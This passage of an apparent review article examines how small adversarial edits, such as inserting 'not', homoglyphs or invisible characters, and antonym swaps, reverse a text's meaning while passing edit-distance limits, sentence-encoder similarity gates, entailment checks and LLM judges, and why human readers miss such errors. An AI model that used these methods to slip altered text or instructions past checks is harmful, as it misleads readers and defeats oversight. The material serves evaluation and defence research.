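- The drug is now safe for **nobody**.

All five sentences are grammatical, so a grammar checker would remove much of the nonsense but leave the reversals and sentences on other subjects, such as "The dog is now safe for children".

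Far fewer edits are possible when an attacker changes a single character. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues derive an upper limit by adding an empty slot before, between and after the characters of a text. A text of 33 characters then has 2 × 33 + 1 = 67 positions, and an attacker can put any character in one of them or empty it. With 26 letters, a space and the empty option, that gives at most 28 × 67 = 1,876 results. Nearly all of them contain a string that isn't an English word, but they include a text with the word "not".

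Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that attacks often need to change only one word. When they ran an existing attack called CLARE on a classifier of film reviews, 66% of its successes changed a single word. For another attack, TextFooler, the share was 49%. On news stories, the shares were 39% and 17%. They argue that the fewer words an attack changes, the closer the altered text is in meaning to the original. This is plausible for synonym swaps, where each swap may add a small error, but it fails when the one changed word is "not", because that change can reverse the sentence's meaning.

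The paper's measure of robustness has a related weakness. It pairs every sentence that the classifier labels correctly with every word in the vocabulary, and reports the share of pairs in which the classifier's answer stays the same wherever the word is substituted into the sentence. The measure does not account for the new sentence's meaning, so a classifier would score lower for correctly changing its answer when "bad" replaced "good". Xu and colleagues' attack does check its results for fluency and similar meaning, so this criticism applies only to the measure.

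### Percentage limits and long texts

Many papers cap the share of words that an attack may change. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) set the cap at 20% for film reviews and 25% for natural language inference. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. The table applies a 25% cap to texts of different lengths, using average lengths that these papers and Huang and colleagues report.

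| Text | Words | Changes allowed at 25% | Share taken up by one changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug sentence | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Sentence in an inference task | 9 | 2 | 11% |
| Short news story | 38 | 9 | 2.6% |
| Film review | 231 | 57 | 0.4% |
| Longer news article | 385 | 96 | 0.3% |

The cap allows 57 changed words in an average film review, enough to reverse every sentence in it. A single reversal also uses a smaller share of the cap as the text gets longer. If the drug sentence were the key line of a 385-word article, changing "now" to "not" would alter 0.3% of the words but mislead a parent who relied on the article just as badly.

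Fixed caps have the opposite problem, because they are loosest for short texts. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) allowed up to 50 replaced words in a film review and 25 in a news story. If those stories averaged 38 words, the figure Huang and colleagues give for the same collection, an attacker could replace about two thirds of a typical story. The paper also states that a lower replacement rate makes altered texts harder for people to tell from the originals. That is reasonable when people compare the two side by side, since there are fewer differences to find, but less clear when they see only the altered text.

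Przybyła and colleagues doubt that any threshold can guarantee that an edited text still deserves its original label, and ask how many words one could swap in a real news piece before it lost its credibility. Their own benchmark sets no threshold. It scores only the attacks that changed the classifier's answer, multiplying the character score by a separate score for similarity of meaning. They added the meaning score partly because a small change, such as a negation, can completely alter what a text means.

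### Changes that nobody can see

Some edits have a large edit distance but no visible effect. Computers store text as numeric codes, and different codes can look the same on screen. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studies such edits, including lookalike letters from other alphabets and characters that take up no space. The paper calls an edit imperceptible if the displayed text doesn't change, or changes too subtly for an average reader using common fonts to notice.

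Their paper prints the string "123" with 97 invisible characters after it, and its title contains 1,000 more. The string is at distance 97 from an ordinary "123", so the two have a character score of only 0.03 even though they look identical, while two sentences that contradict each other score 0.97. Replacing the "a" in "safe" with the matching Cyrillic letter gives a distance of 1 in characters and 1 in words, the same as changing "now" to "not". The Cyrillic letter changes only the underlying code, while changing "now" to "not" also changes the appearance and the meaning.

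Texts that nobody has tampered with can also differ in this way. Some programs store "é" as one character and others as an "e" followed by an accent, so two copies of the same French sentence may have an edit distance above zero. Software that compares texts therefore often converts them to a standard form first.

Boucher and colleagues also suggest comparing images of the two displayed texts pixel by pixel, a measure that works for photographs. It correctly gives zero for invisible characters. But images of "now" and "not" differ in only one letter, so the measured difference would still be small even when the swap reverses the meaning.

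These alterations fool some models less often than they used to. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), the most popular language models can often recognise a lookalike character and read it as the original, though they still miss some. The paper also notes that certain official lookalikes of the digit 7 don't look much like a 7, so choosing a character from a list of lookalikes doesn't guarantee that readers will miss the change.

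### Why researchers still count edits

Edit counts are quick to compute. Comparing two versions of the drug sentence requires filling in a 34 × 34 table, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. The counts are also exact, and anyone who uses the same definition will get the same number, whereas a language model's score depends on which model is used. Morris and colleagues left overlap, one of their four requirements, out of their evaluation because it is easy to check automatically.

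Problems arise when researchers use the count to measure something else. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) write in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that popular attacks limit this distance to make their changes imperceptible. The 2024 paper on character-level attacks presents a low distance as a way to find altered texts that are similar to the original, hard to detect and faithful to its meaning. Its attack, Charmer, fooled a classifier of film-review sentences every time, with an average of about 1.5 character edits, while TextFooler succeeded 95% of the time and needed about 17. But the paper allowed up to ten character edits for most tasks, and every reversal of meaning in the table of five edits fits within that limit.

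A limit on character edits works best for misspellings, provided that another rule keeps out real words. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) allows changes to up to 10% of the characters in a news story. In the drug sentence, that limit would allow three edits, enough for "not" or "unsafe". But *HotFlip* also uses a rule of the kind described earlier, rejecting any change that produces a word in the vocabulary. The remaining changes are mostly typos like "mooP" for "mood", and limiting their number keeps the text readable.

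Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to choose the topic of 600 news stories, half of them altered. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. The researchers conclude that their edits rarely alter a sentence's meaning, but choosing between "World" and "Business" tests only whether the topic label still fits, and a story with an added "not" would usually pass too. The result is better evidence that people could still read the stories than that their meaning was unchanged.

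The same paper observed that changes to words are much more likely to alter meaning than changes to characters, and gave "good" and "bad" as its example. For attacks on words it therefore imposed three further rules:

- The model's vectors for the old and new words must be similar, with a score above 0.8.
- Both words must be the same part of speech.
- The attack may not replace stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "is".

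The third rule would normally protect "not" from replacement, since most lists of stop words include it, though Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced the rule because replacing a stop word usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. Under all three rules, they could create only 41 altered texts with one or two changed words, from about 2% of the film-review sentences the classifier had labelled correctly.

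The edit count therefore did little to protect meaning in *HotFlip*, for characters or for words. Later human studies suggest the same, including one in which the number of altered words did not predict whether people kept the original label. Huang and colleagues, whose method guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same within a given edit distance, acknowledge that a few edits can change a text's meaning in some tasks. They mention sentiment analysis, where the answer may depend on one adjective or the presence of "not", and contrast it with fake news detection, which relies more on features of the whole text.

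## Can automatic similarity scores detect a reversed meaning?

Edit counts can't distinguish a reversal from a typo, so many attacks also use a score for similarity of meaning. The score usually comes from a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers called a vector. Two sentences are then compared by comparing their vectors.

### How a sentence encoder compares two sentences

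The encoder first converts each sentence into a vector of fixed length, often about a thousand numbers. A program then computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uₖvₖ / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖).

Here uₖ is the k-th number in u, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program accepts the sentences as equivalent if the cosine reaches a chosen cut-off. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, required at least 0.84 when they compared defences against word-swapping attacks. Earlier attacks used 0.8 or 0.5, according to *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. A later section covers cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.98 that researchers set from human ratings.

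To see what can go wrong, suppose each sentence is represented by three numbers. The first two reflect topic and wording, and the third is positive if the sentence affirms something and negative if it denies it.

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe for children | (5, 5, 1) | 1 |
| The drug is not safe for children | (5, 5, −1) | 49/51 ≈ 0.96 |
| Children can take the drug safely | (6, 3, 1) | 46/48.4 ≈ 0.95 |

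Both altered sentences pass a cut-off of 0.84, and the reversal scores higher than the paraphrase. The third number fully encodes the negation, but the cosine adds up contributions from all three numbers, and the other two contribute much more. Real vectors have no single number for negation, but their cosines often behave similarly.

### Why opposites end up close together

Many models learn word vectors from the contexts in which words appear, on the assumption that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. This works for "pricey" and "expensive", but Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that "east" and "west" also occur in nearly identical contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Most of the attacks that Li and colleagues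 tested could replace a word with any of its 50 nearest GloVe neighbours, so only the sentence-level score could block a swap like "expensive" for "inexpensive".

Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted existing vectors to push antonyms apart, using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from reference databases. With the distance between two words defined as d = 1 − cos, their method searches for new vectors that minimize the sum of three costs:

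- For each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d). This reaches zero once the two vectors are at least at right angles.
- For each synonym pair, d itself, which pulls the words together.
- For each word and its original neighbours, any increase in their distance. This keeps the rest of the vocabulary in place.

The researchers tested the result on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning. The correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for another team's paraphrase-trained vectors. In the paraphrase-trained vectors, "north" and "south" no longer looked like near-synonyms, but "bride" and "groom" still did. A successor, *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), moves a pair only when its position looks wrong relative to other words.

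Adjusted vectors can replace a thesaurus as a source of candidate synonyms, but the whole sentence still needs a separate check because each word has the same vector wherever it appears. The vectors don't reveal the change in meaning when "not" is inserted, or when "I haven't eaten kumquats" becomes "I haven't eaten fruit".

Sentence encoders take the other words into account, but they still have some of the same problem. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, attribute the high cosine similarity between "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to learning from context. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, adds that the human ratings used to test encoders mostly reflect topic. On the usual scale, rescaled to 0–1, a pair gets 0 if the topics differ and 0.6 if the sentences are roughly equivalent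 but differ in something important. The scale has no clear score for two sentences that differ only by a "not".

### Attacks on the score itself

A similarity score is the output of a model, so an attacker can search for texts that fool that model instead of the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* presents an attack that finds these second-order examples.

The attack replaces words with antonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. It succeeds if the similarity score S(x, x′) stays at or above a cut-off ε and at least γ words have changed, with γ set to 3 in the main experiments. The attack uses the language model GPT-2 to screen out antonyms that are much less likely in context than the original word. It searches for swaps with beam search, which keeps several promising versions of the text at each step and tries further swaps on each. In one example, two swaps changed "Two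 men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a common choice in attack papers, gave this pair a similarity score of 0.93.

The experiments compared USE, which represents each text as one vector, with BERTScore, which matches the tokens of one text with similar tokens in the other. The paper ran the antonym attack and an ordinary synonym attack with each score at many cut-offs. A good score should accept many synonym swaps before it accepts antonym swaps. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the scores did this, USE got between 0.38 and 0.73 and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59, and USE was ahead in all nine comparisons. At any given cut-off, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. The paper concludes that USE is an effective check and that BERTScore is nearly useless as one.

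That conclusion doesn't carry over to one-word reversals. The attack had to change three words, and it couldn't replace stop words or insert anything, so it never added a "not". In a side test on pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, BERTScore did slightly better than USE, and the paper suggests it may be better for measuring changes of one or two words. Antonym swaps can also offset each other, so that the meaning changes without contradicting the original. In one review, a film that "may please those who love" noisy pop soundtracks became one that "may displease those who hate" them, with a score of 0.92.

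### Scores for sentences and their opposites

More recent studies have tested single edits. The table combines examples from Cao and from Truong and colleagues with others from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), and Frias's *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026).

| Original | Cosine with a negated or opposite version | Cosine with a version close in meaning | Source |
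|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity | 0.93–0.97 in nine encoders | 0.82–0.95 | Cao |
| Global warming is real | 0.81 ("is a hoax") | 0.78 ("There is no doubt that…") | Truong and colleagues |
| A long sentence saying that grant money "may be available" | 0.98 | 0.96 ("may very well be") | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
| Evidence of tumour | 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 in three encoders | – | *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* |
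| Withhold the study drug… | 0.96 ("Administer…") | – | Frias |

In every comparison the table allows, the version with the opposite meaning scores at least as high as the harmless one. The polar bear and grant examples are weaker evidence because "may help" and "may not help" can both be true, but the other three pairs are real reversals.

Encoders sometimes get the order right. In Cao's larger test, when people had rated a sentence and its paraphrase as nearly equivalent, the encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation about 77% of the time. When people had rated the two as mostly similar, between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher about half the time.

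A cosine of 0.96 is hard to interpret by itself, because some encoders give high scores even to unrelated sentences. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, therefore measured how much of its own range each score spends on a decisive edit:

margin = (score for identical texts − score after the edit) / (score for identical texts − score for unrelated texts).

Baral made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. More than half swapped "doit" (must) and "peut" (may), which weakens or strengthens a rule. Others removed a negation, swapped "before" and "after", or swapped the insurer and the insured. One version of BERTScore gave 1.000 to identical texts, 0.982 to edited ones and 0.193 to unrelated ones. Its margin, the drop for edited texts divided by the drop for unrelated ones, was 0.018/0.807, or about 0.022. None of the seven encoders and BERTScore variants had a margin above 0.039. Measuring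 the share of words in common gave a larger margin, 0.079.

BERTScore does no better on longer medical texts. *MedMeta* (2026) used it to score conclusions that language models had drawn from research evidence, some of it deliberately negated. One model's conclusions scored 0.855 with the true evidence and 0.845 with the negated evidence. In four of the six set-ups, the conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher.

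Frias examined software that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and their lowest similarity was 0.83. Frias attributes this to how people write. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1, reversals in Frias's examples scored about 0.72 against the original, and full rewrites only about 0.06. A score that responds mainly to wording will therefore wrongly rate reversals as closer to the original than full rewrites.

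To separate the two effects, Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that overlapped equally with the original. The two strongest encoders ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind, but they suggest that good encoders represent negation and that differences in wording usually have a larger effect on the scores. The best cut-off also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared, so no single cut-off worked well.

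*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) largely removed shared wording by comparing text across languages. It tested whether encoders scored a translation of an English sentence as closer to that sentence than to an edited version of it. Encoders did best when the edit was a negation, and worse when it used an antonym, swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with a more general one. Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs where only one sentence had changed.

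Cosine similarity works better for less adversarial edits. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording questions without changing their meaning, found that cosine similarity correlated with a language model's judgments of whether the meaning was preserved, while edit distance barely correlated with them. Cosine similarity can therefore replace a human reader for discarding texts that have drifted far from the original, but not for deciding whether a one-word change reversed the meaning.

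### Training a score on negated sentences

BLEURT is a model that rates machine-written text against a reference text. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example in which the version BLEURT-20 gave a sentence's negation a score of 0.67. The researchers wrote a program that negates a sentence's main verb by adding "not", or removes the "not" if there is one. They combined its output with existing collections to get 68,780 pairs of sentences, half negated and half paraphrased, and trained a small BLEURT model to score the negations 0 and the paraphrases 1.

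On a test of translation errors, the new model's sensitivity to negation (how far its score dropped) was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20. Its sensitivity was also higher than BLEURT-20's for antonyms (0.38 compared with 0.09) and misspellings (0.28 compared with 0.06). For replaced numbers it was only 0.09, so a tenfold error in a dose might barely lower the score. Some of the differences between the two models may come from the new one's smaller starting model rather than from its training.

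Truong and colleagues trained an encoder on sets of three sentences, such as "I will go to school", "I will probably go to school" and "I will not go to school". Training pulled the first two together and pushed the third away. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine between the original sentence and the version with "no doubt" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. In a search test built around negation, the encoder matched both of two contrasting queries to the right documents 41% of the time, up from 8% before training. An encoder trained by Anschütz and colleagues scored 18%, and guessing would score 25%. Because "will probably" counts as a good match for "will" in training, Truong and colleagues' encoder is a poor choice for catching edits that only weaken a claim.

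Both encoders became worse at ordinary search, with average scores dropping from 43 to about 36 on a standard set of tests. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) explains why search conflicts with detecting reversed meanings. Someone searching for texts about a drug's safety wants those that call it "safe" and those that call it "not safe" to rank near the top, but a check on meaning must distinguish them.

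Cao avoids retraining by giving more weight to the numbers in a vector that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. The original vectors remain available for search. In the invented example above, tripling the third number lowers the reversal's cosine from 0.96 to 0.69 and leaves the paraphrase's at about 0.96. With weights learned from 200 training examples, the average accuracy of eight encoders at picking the true paraphrase from three sentences rose from 59% to 74% on a test that mixed negations and antonyms. But weights learned from simple "not" sentences raised accuracy on this harder test by only about 2 points. A score trained on negation can replace a general one for the kinds of negation in its training data, but it needs testing before it is used for anything else.

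### Testing entailment in both directions

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines two texts A and B as equivalent if each entails the other:

A ≡ B if and only if A ⇒ B and B ⇒ A.

Models for natural language inference label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, so a program can run one in each direction and combine the answers. A perfect model would give these results:

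| Edit | Original ⇒ edited | Edited ⇒ original | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe → The drug is not safe | Contradiction | Contradiction | Reversed |
| You must take it → You may take it | Entailment | Neutral | Weakened |
| I haven't eaten kumquats → I haven't eaten fruit | Neutral | Entailment | Strengthened |
| The drug is safe for children → Children can take the drug safely | Entailment | Entailment | Same meaning |

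This suits reversing edits because contradiction is one of the possible answers and the definition doesn't depend on shared words. A cosine is a single number, so it can't show whether an edit weakened or strengthened a claim. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes contradictions as pairs that receive low similarity scores, but the cosines above show how often encoders fail to give them low scores.

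In Baral's test on statutes, two-way entailment had a margin of 0.670, far above the encoders' 0.02 to 0.04. Michail and colleagues used two-way entailment as a filter, keeping an edited sentence only if the model detected no strong entailment in either direction. When they inspected 200 pairs from each of three datasets, 99% to 100% differed in meaning as intended. The filter therefore let through very few edits that left the meaning unchanged, though the inspection doesn't show how many real changes it discarded.

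The labelling models make mistakes even on easy cases. Baral's model gave sentences paired with themselves an average entailment probability of 0.78, when the right answer is 1. Baral also warns that the model may succeed because the training data for inference models contains many negations and antonyms like those in the test.

Frias's results support that worry. An inference model ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time on one set of examples and 53% on a second, separately written set. The second set was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 71%. Some of the texts were instructions, such as "Withhold the study drug", which are neither true nor false, so entailment doesn't strictly apply to them. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) reports 85% success for an inference model on 400 hand-labelled items, and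 98% for the language model GPT-4. On this evidence, two-way entailment can replace a cosine cut-off for short factual statements, but it can't yet replace people for instructions or unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Asking a language model

A researcher can also ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same thing. Some models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two models on 529 reviews with edited remarks about food or service, asking whether each aspect was the same in both versions. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the majority of human raters 92% of the time, while a single rater agreed with the other raters 90% to 91% of the time. The smaller model, Qwen3-32B, agreed only 77% to 84% of the time, mostly because it reported changes that people hadn't.

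High agreement between people and an automatic check is less informative when nearly all the pairs are equivalent. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that people agreed with an automatic check on 97% to 98% of 1,072 question pairs that the check had already accepted. Few accepted pairs were therefore bad, but the figure doesn't measure how many reversals the check would catch. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o and people gave paraphrases the same rating on a five-point scale 83% of the time. The paper cautions that agreement statistics are harder to interpret when most ratings are alike.

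In *SECA* (2025), the language model accepted every pair that either of two human annotators accepted. But one annotator rejected 23% of the pairs the model accepted, and the other rejected 32%.

Model judges are also weakest at detecting small changes. The two models in *Decodability Is Not Validity* accepted between 52% and 88% of texts with a minor planted change of fact, partly because their instructions allowed minor differences. Baral's judge, a DeepSeek model, correlated more closely with law students' average ratings of simplified insurance clauses than a typical individual student did (0.755 against 0.597). But it gave edited statutes an average of 6.69 out of 10, even though the edits had changed what the law required.

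Much of that leniency came from the instructions, which told the judge to deduct one point per error, so a reversed rule could count as just one error. With a simpler instruction, its margin rose to 0.687, about the same as for two-way entailment. Its scores also depended on the direction of the edit. Changing "must" to "may" scored 4.72, while changing "may" to "must" scored 8.02, so the judge seems to have rated how serious a change was rather than whether there was one.

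A judge has to be tested on both harmless edits and edits that change the meaning, since one that always answered "same" would pass the first test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran both tests on seven model judges that decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of small edits that should have mattered, such as deleting a "may". Judging overclaiming is a different task from judging equivalence, so the second figure may not apply to equivalence. *perturber* made a similar comparison for equivalence, and a Llama model answered "same meaning" for 67% of rewrites meant to preserve a question's meaning and 15% of those meant to change it.

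*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that language models often repeat their answer when a question is negated, so a model judge may share this weakness with the model under attack. A model judge can replace people in filtering out bad candidates, because a wrong rejection loses only a usable example. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, the strict rule for accepting edits rejected half of the good ones, but 94% of the edits it accepted were correct. People still need to check a sample of the accepted edits for reversals that the judge missed.

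## Do readers notice a changed letter or a changed "not"?

People are still the final check on whether a small edit matters, but they overlook much of what is on the page. Psychologists have measured how much they miss, mostly using misprints and typing errors rather than deliberate attacks. Nearly all of these errors leave a misspelled word or an ungrammatical sentence. Adding or deleting "not" usually leaves neither, so the results apply only indirectly to edits that reverse a sentence's meaning.

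### Jumbled and replaced letters

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested the claim that jumbled words are easy to read whatever the order of their letters. A text that circulated online in the early 2000s had attributed this finding to Cambridge researchers, but no such research existed. Rayner's team swapped neighbouring letters in every content word of more than four letters, about 40% of all the words, and tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 of the altered sentences.

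| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Words read per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half said they hadn't understood a few words. Slower reading doesn't prove that they noticed each misspelling. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, people are quite often unaware of letter swaps inside a word.

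Replacing letters slows reading more than swapping them, because a jumbled word still contains all the letters a reader needs to identify it. In an earlier experiment that Rayner and colleagues summarise, reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced the inner ones ("pncblem") and tripled when the new letters looked different ("prkylem"). It quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced those at the start of the word ("fyoblem").

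Changing "now" to "not" also replaces a letter, but it leaves no misspelling to slow readers down. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, make a similar point about E-Z Reader, a leading model of eye movements. In the model's first stage, the reader checks whether a word's spelling is familiar. This check should catch "posibility" but not "eats" where the sentence needs "eat". "Not" would pass the same check wherever it appeared.

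### Repeated, missing and swapped words

Many people have missed a doubled "the" while reading. To find out how often this happens, Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, wrote 36 sentences with four versions each. One was correct, one repeated "the" ("jumped off the the swing"), one repeated the noun ("the swing swing") and one left out "the" ("jumped off swing"). Each of 51 students saw one version of every sentence, mixed with 72 unrelated, correct sentences. After the student finished each sentence, a question replaced it. For the 36 test sentences, the question was "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" The other 72 had ordinary comprehension questions, so that the students would read for meaning instead of looking for mistakes.

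Later experiments in the same laboratory used this method to study other errors. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading*, swapped neighbouring words. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, gave singular subjects plural verbs.

| Error | Example | Share of errors noticed |
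|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | 90% |
| Swapped words | The boy on sat the school bus | about 86% |
| Wrong verb form | The driveway were slick | 82% |
| Missing "the" | jumped off swing | 67.5% |
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% |
| Wrong verb form after a plural noun | The editor of the magazines are reviewing | 22% and 35.5% in two experiments |

In the first study, the students wrongly objected to only 3% of the correct versions, so guessing explains little of the results. The figures may still be higher than they would be in everyday reading, because the students soon learned that some sentences contained errors.

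In Staub, Dodge and Cohen's study, students noticed a repeated "the" only 66% of the time even when they looked directly at both copies. Skipping one copy made them more likely to miss the repetition, but by less than the researchers had expected. Students noticed a repeated noun about 90% of the time, whether they looked at both copies or just one.

Word length alone doesn't explain the difference. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) describes an experiment by Healy and Zangara in which people read aloud sentences containing "the the" or "one one". They failed to say the word twice more than 30% of the time for "the", but less than 5% of the time for "one", which also has three letters.

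Hasty reading is not the main reason people miss these errors either. Slower adults noticed slightly more errors in several of these experiments, but 17 children aged seven and eight, who read very slowly and often looked at both copies of a repeated "the", reported only 18% of the repetitions. They objected to correct sentences at about the same rate.

Mirault and colleagues (2018) had already asked people for quick judgments of five-word French sentences, some with two words swapped. People wrongly accepted sentences like "The white was cat big" on 12% to 16% of trials. They made errors on only about 3% of trials with correct sentences or with ungrammatical ones like "The white was cat slowly", which no single swap can repair. People therefore overlook a swap mainly when reversing it would produce a sensible sentence. Huang and Staub found a similar rate in English, where readers missed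 13.3% of the swaps in the first experiment. Misses were more common when both words were short.

Readers missed the most errors in sentences like "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles", where a plural noun stands just before the verb. In the first experiment, they objected to 21.7% of these sentences, compared with 8.5% of the correct ones. When the researchers later showed 28 of the participants one of these sentences on paper, without a time limit, 20 called it ungrammatical and explained why, which shows that they knew the rule. In the second experiment, the researchers mixed in obvious errors like "The driveway were slick", and detection of the harder ones rose to 35.5%. What readers notice therefore depends partly on what they expect, so results from people asked to look for altered text can't be assumed to hold for people who aren't looking.

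### Guessing what the writer meant

One explanation for these lapses is that readers are guessing sensibly. Writers make slips and eyes misread, so a good reader tries to recover the sentence that the writer intended. *Rational inference* and *the noisy-channel theory* are two names for this account. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) sets out its central formula, which in words is

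P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended).

The left side is the probability that the writer intended a particular sentence, given the one on the page. The first term on the right is the probability that anyone would say the intended sentence, and the second is the probability that it would become the one on the page. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A reader works out the product for each candidate sentence and compares the results.

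Staub, Dodge and Cohen use this idea to explain why readers miss a repeated "the". Readers' eyes often land on a "the" that they have already recognized in peripheral vision, so an apparent "the the" could easily be one word processed twice. This seldom happens with a longer noun, so readers accept that a repeated noun really appears twice.

Gibson and colleagues (2013) varied both terms on the right in their experiments. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often answered questions as though it said "to the daughter". Readers were much less willing to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", presumably because people drop words by accident more often than they add them. They also made fewer corrections when many other sentences in the experiment were odd, since an odd sentence was then more likely to be deliberate. *Constraints on Exchange Edits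 During Noisy-Channel Inference* (2025) reports the same effect of odd sentences in German.

In an experiment by Poppels and Levy (2016), readers were fairly likely to understand "The ball fell from the floor to the table" as a fall from the table to the floor. They used their knowledge of how balls fall to correct for the swapped "from" and "to".

We can apply the formula to a missing "not". Suppose a reader sees "The drug is safe for children" and considers two possibilities: the writer meant exactly that, or meant "The drug is not safe for children" and lost the "not". Suppose also that a "not" goes missing once in every 1,000 sentences that need one, and that writers who mean "safe" always write it correctly. If the reader had no opinion about the drug beforehand, the two products are

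- meant "safe": 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- meant "not safe": 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005.

The probability that a "not" is missing is 0.0005 / (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 0.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

| Sentence and reader | Probability beforehand that the writer would mean this | Probability that a "not" is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug is safe for children", no prior opinion | 50% | 0.1% |
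| "The drug is safe for children", reader thinks it is almost certainly dangerous | 1% | 9% |
| "Bleach is safe to drink" | 0.001% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any small error rate. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the reader should accept the sentence as written unless its opposite was already about 1,000 times as likely. So even a reader with strong doubts about the drug should usually believe the altered sentence.

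This reasoning assumes that errors are accidental. An attacker can delete a "not" whenever it suits them, so a reader who suspects tampering should assume a much higher error rate. If an attacker had deleted half of all "not"s, the 0.1% in the first row would become 33%.

The formula also gives the meaning a reader should settle on, which is different from whether the reader notices an error. Someone who reads "Bleach is safe to drink" might notice the missing "not", or might supply it without realising and still get the right message.

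Fang (2023) explains in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)'s Noisy-Channel Inference* that Gibson and colleagues estimated P(seen | intended) from the edit (Levenshtein) distance between the two sentences, following earlier work by Roger Levy. This is close to the measure's original use in error correction. But the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why readers supply a missing "to" more readily than they ignore an extra one. Fang considers it a poor model both of how people misread and of how they think others make mistakes.

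### Unnoticed errors leave almost no trace in eye movements

Gibson and colleagues assumed that a reader first perceives the sentence as printed and then corrects it. If so, readers should hesitate briefly at the error, even when they end up accepting the sentence. Readers do slow down or look back when they notice something wrong. In the 2026 study, they spent about 746 milliseconds longer on sentences with a verb error that they went on to reject than on those they accepted.

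When readers accepted these sentences, their total reading time was about the same as for correct ones. They spent roughly 20 milliseconds longer around the verb, which the researchers could explain by "are" being less predictable after "editor" than after "editors". Huang and Staub likewise found no detectable disruption when readers missed a swap, and their review reports the same for a repeated "the". These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people see an error and then correct it.

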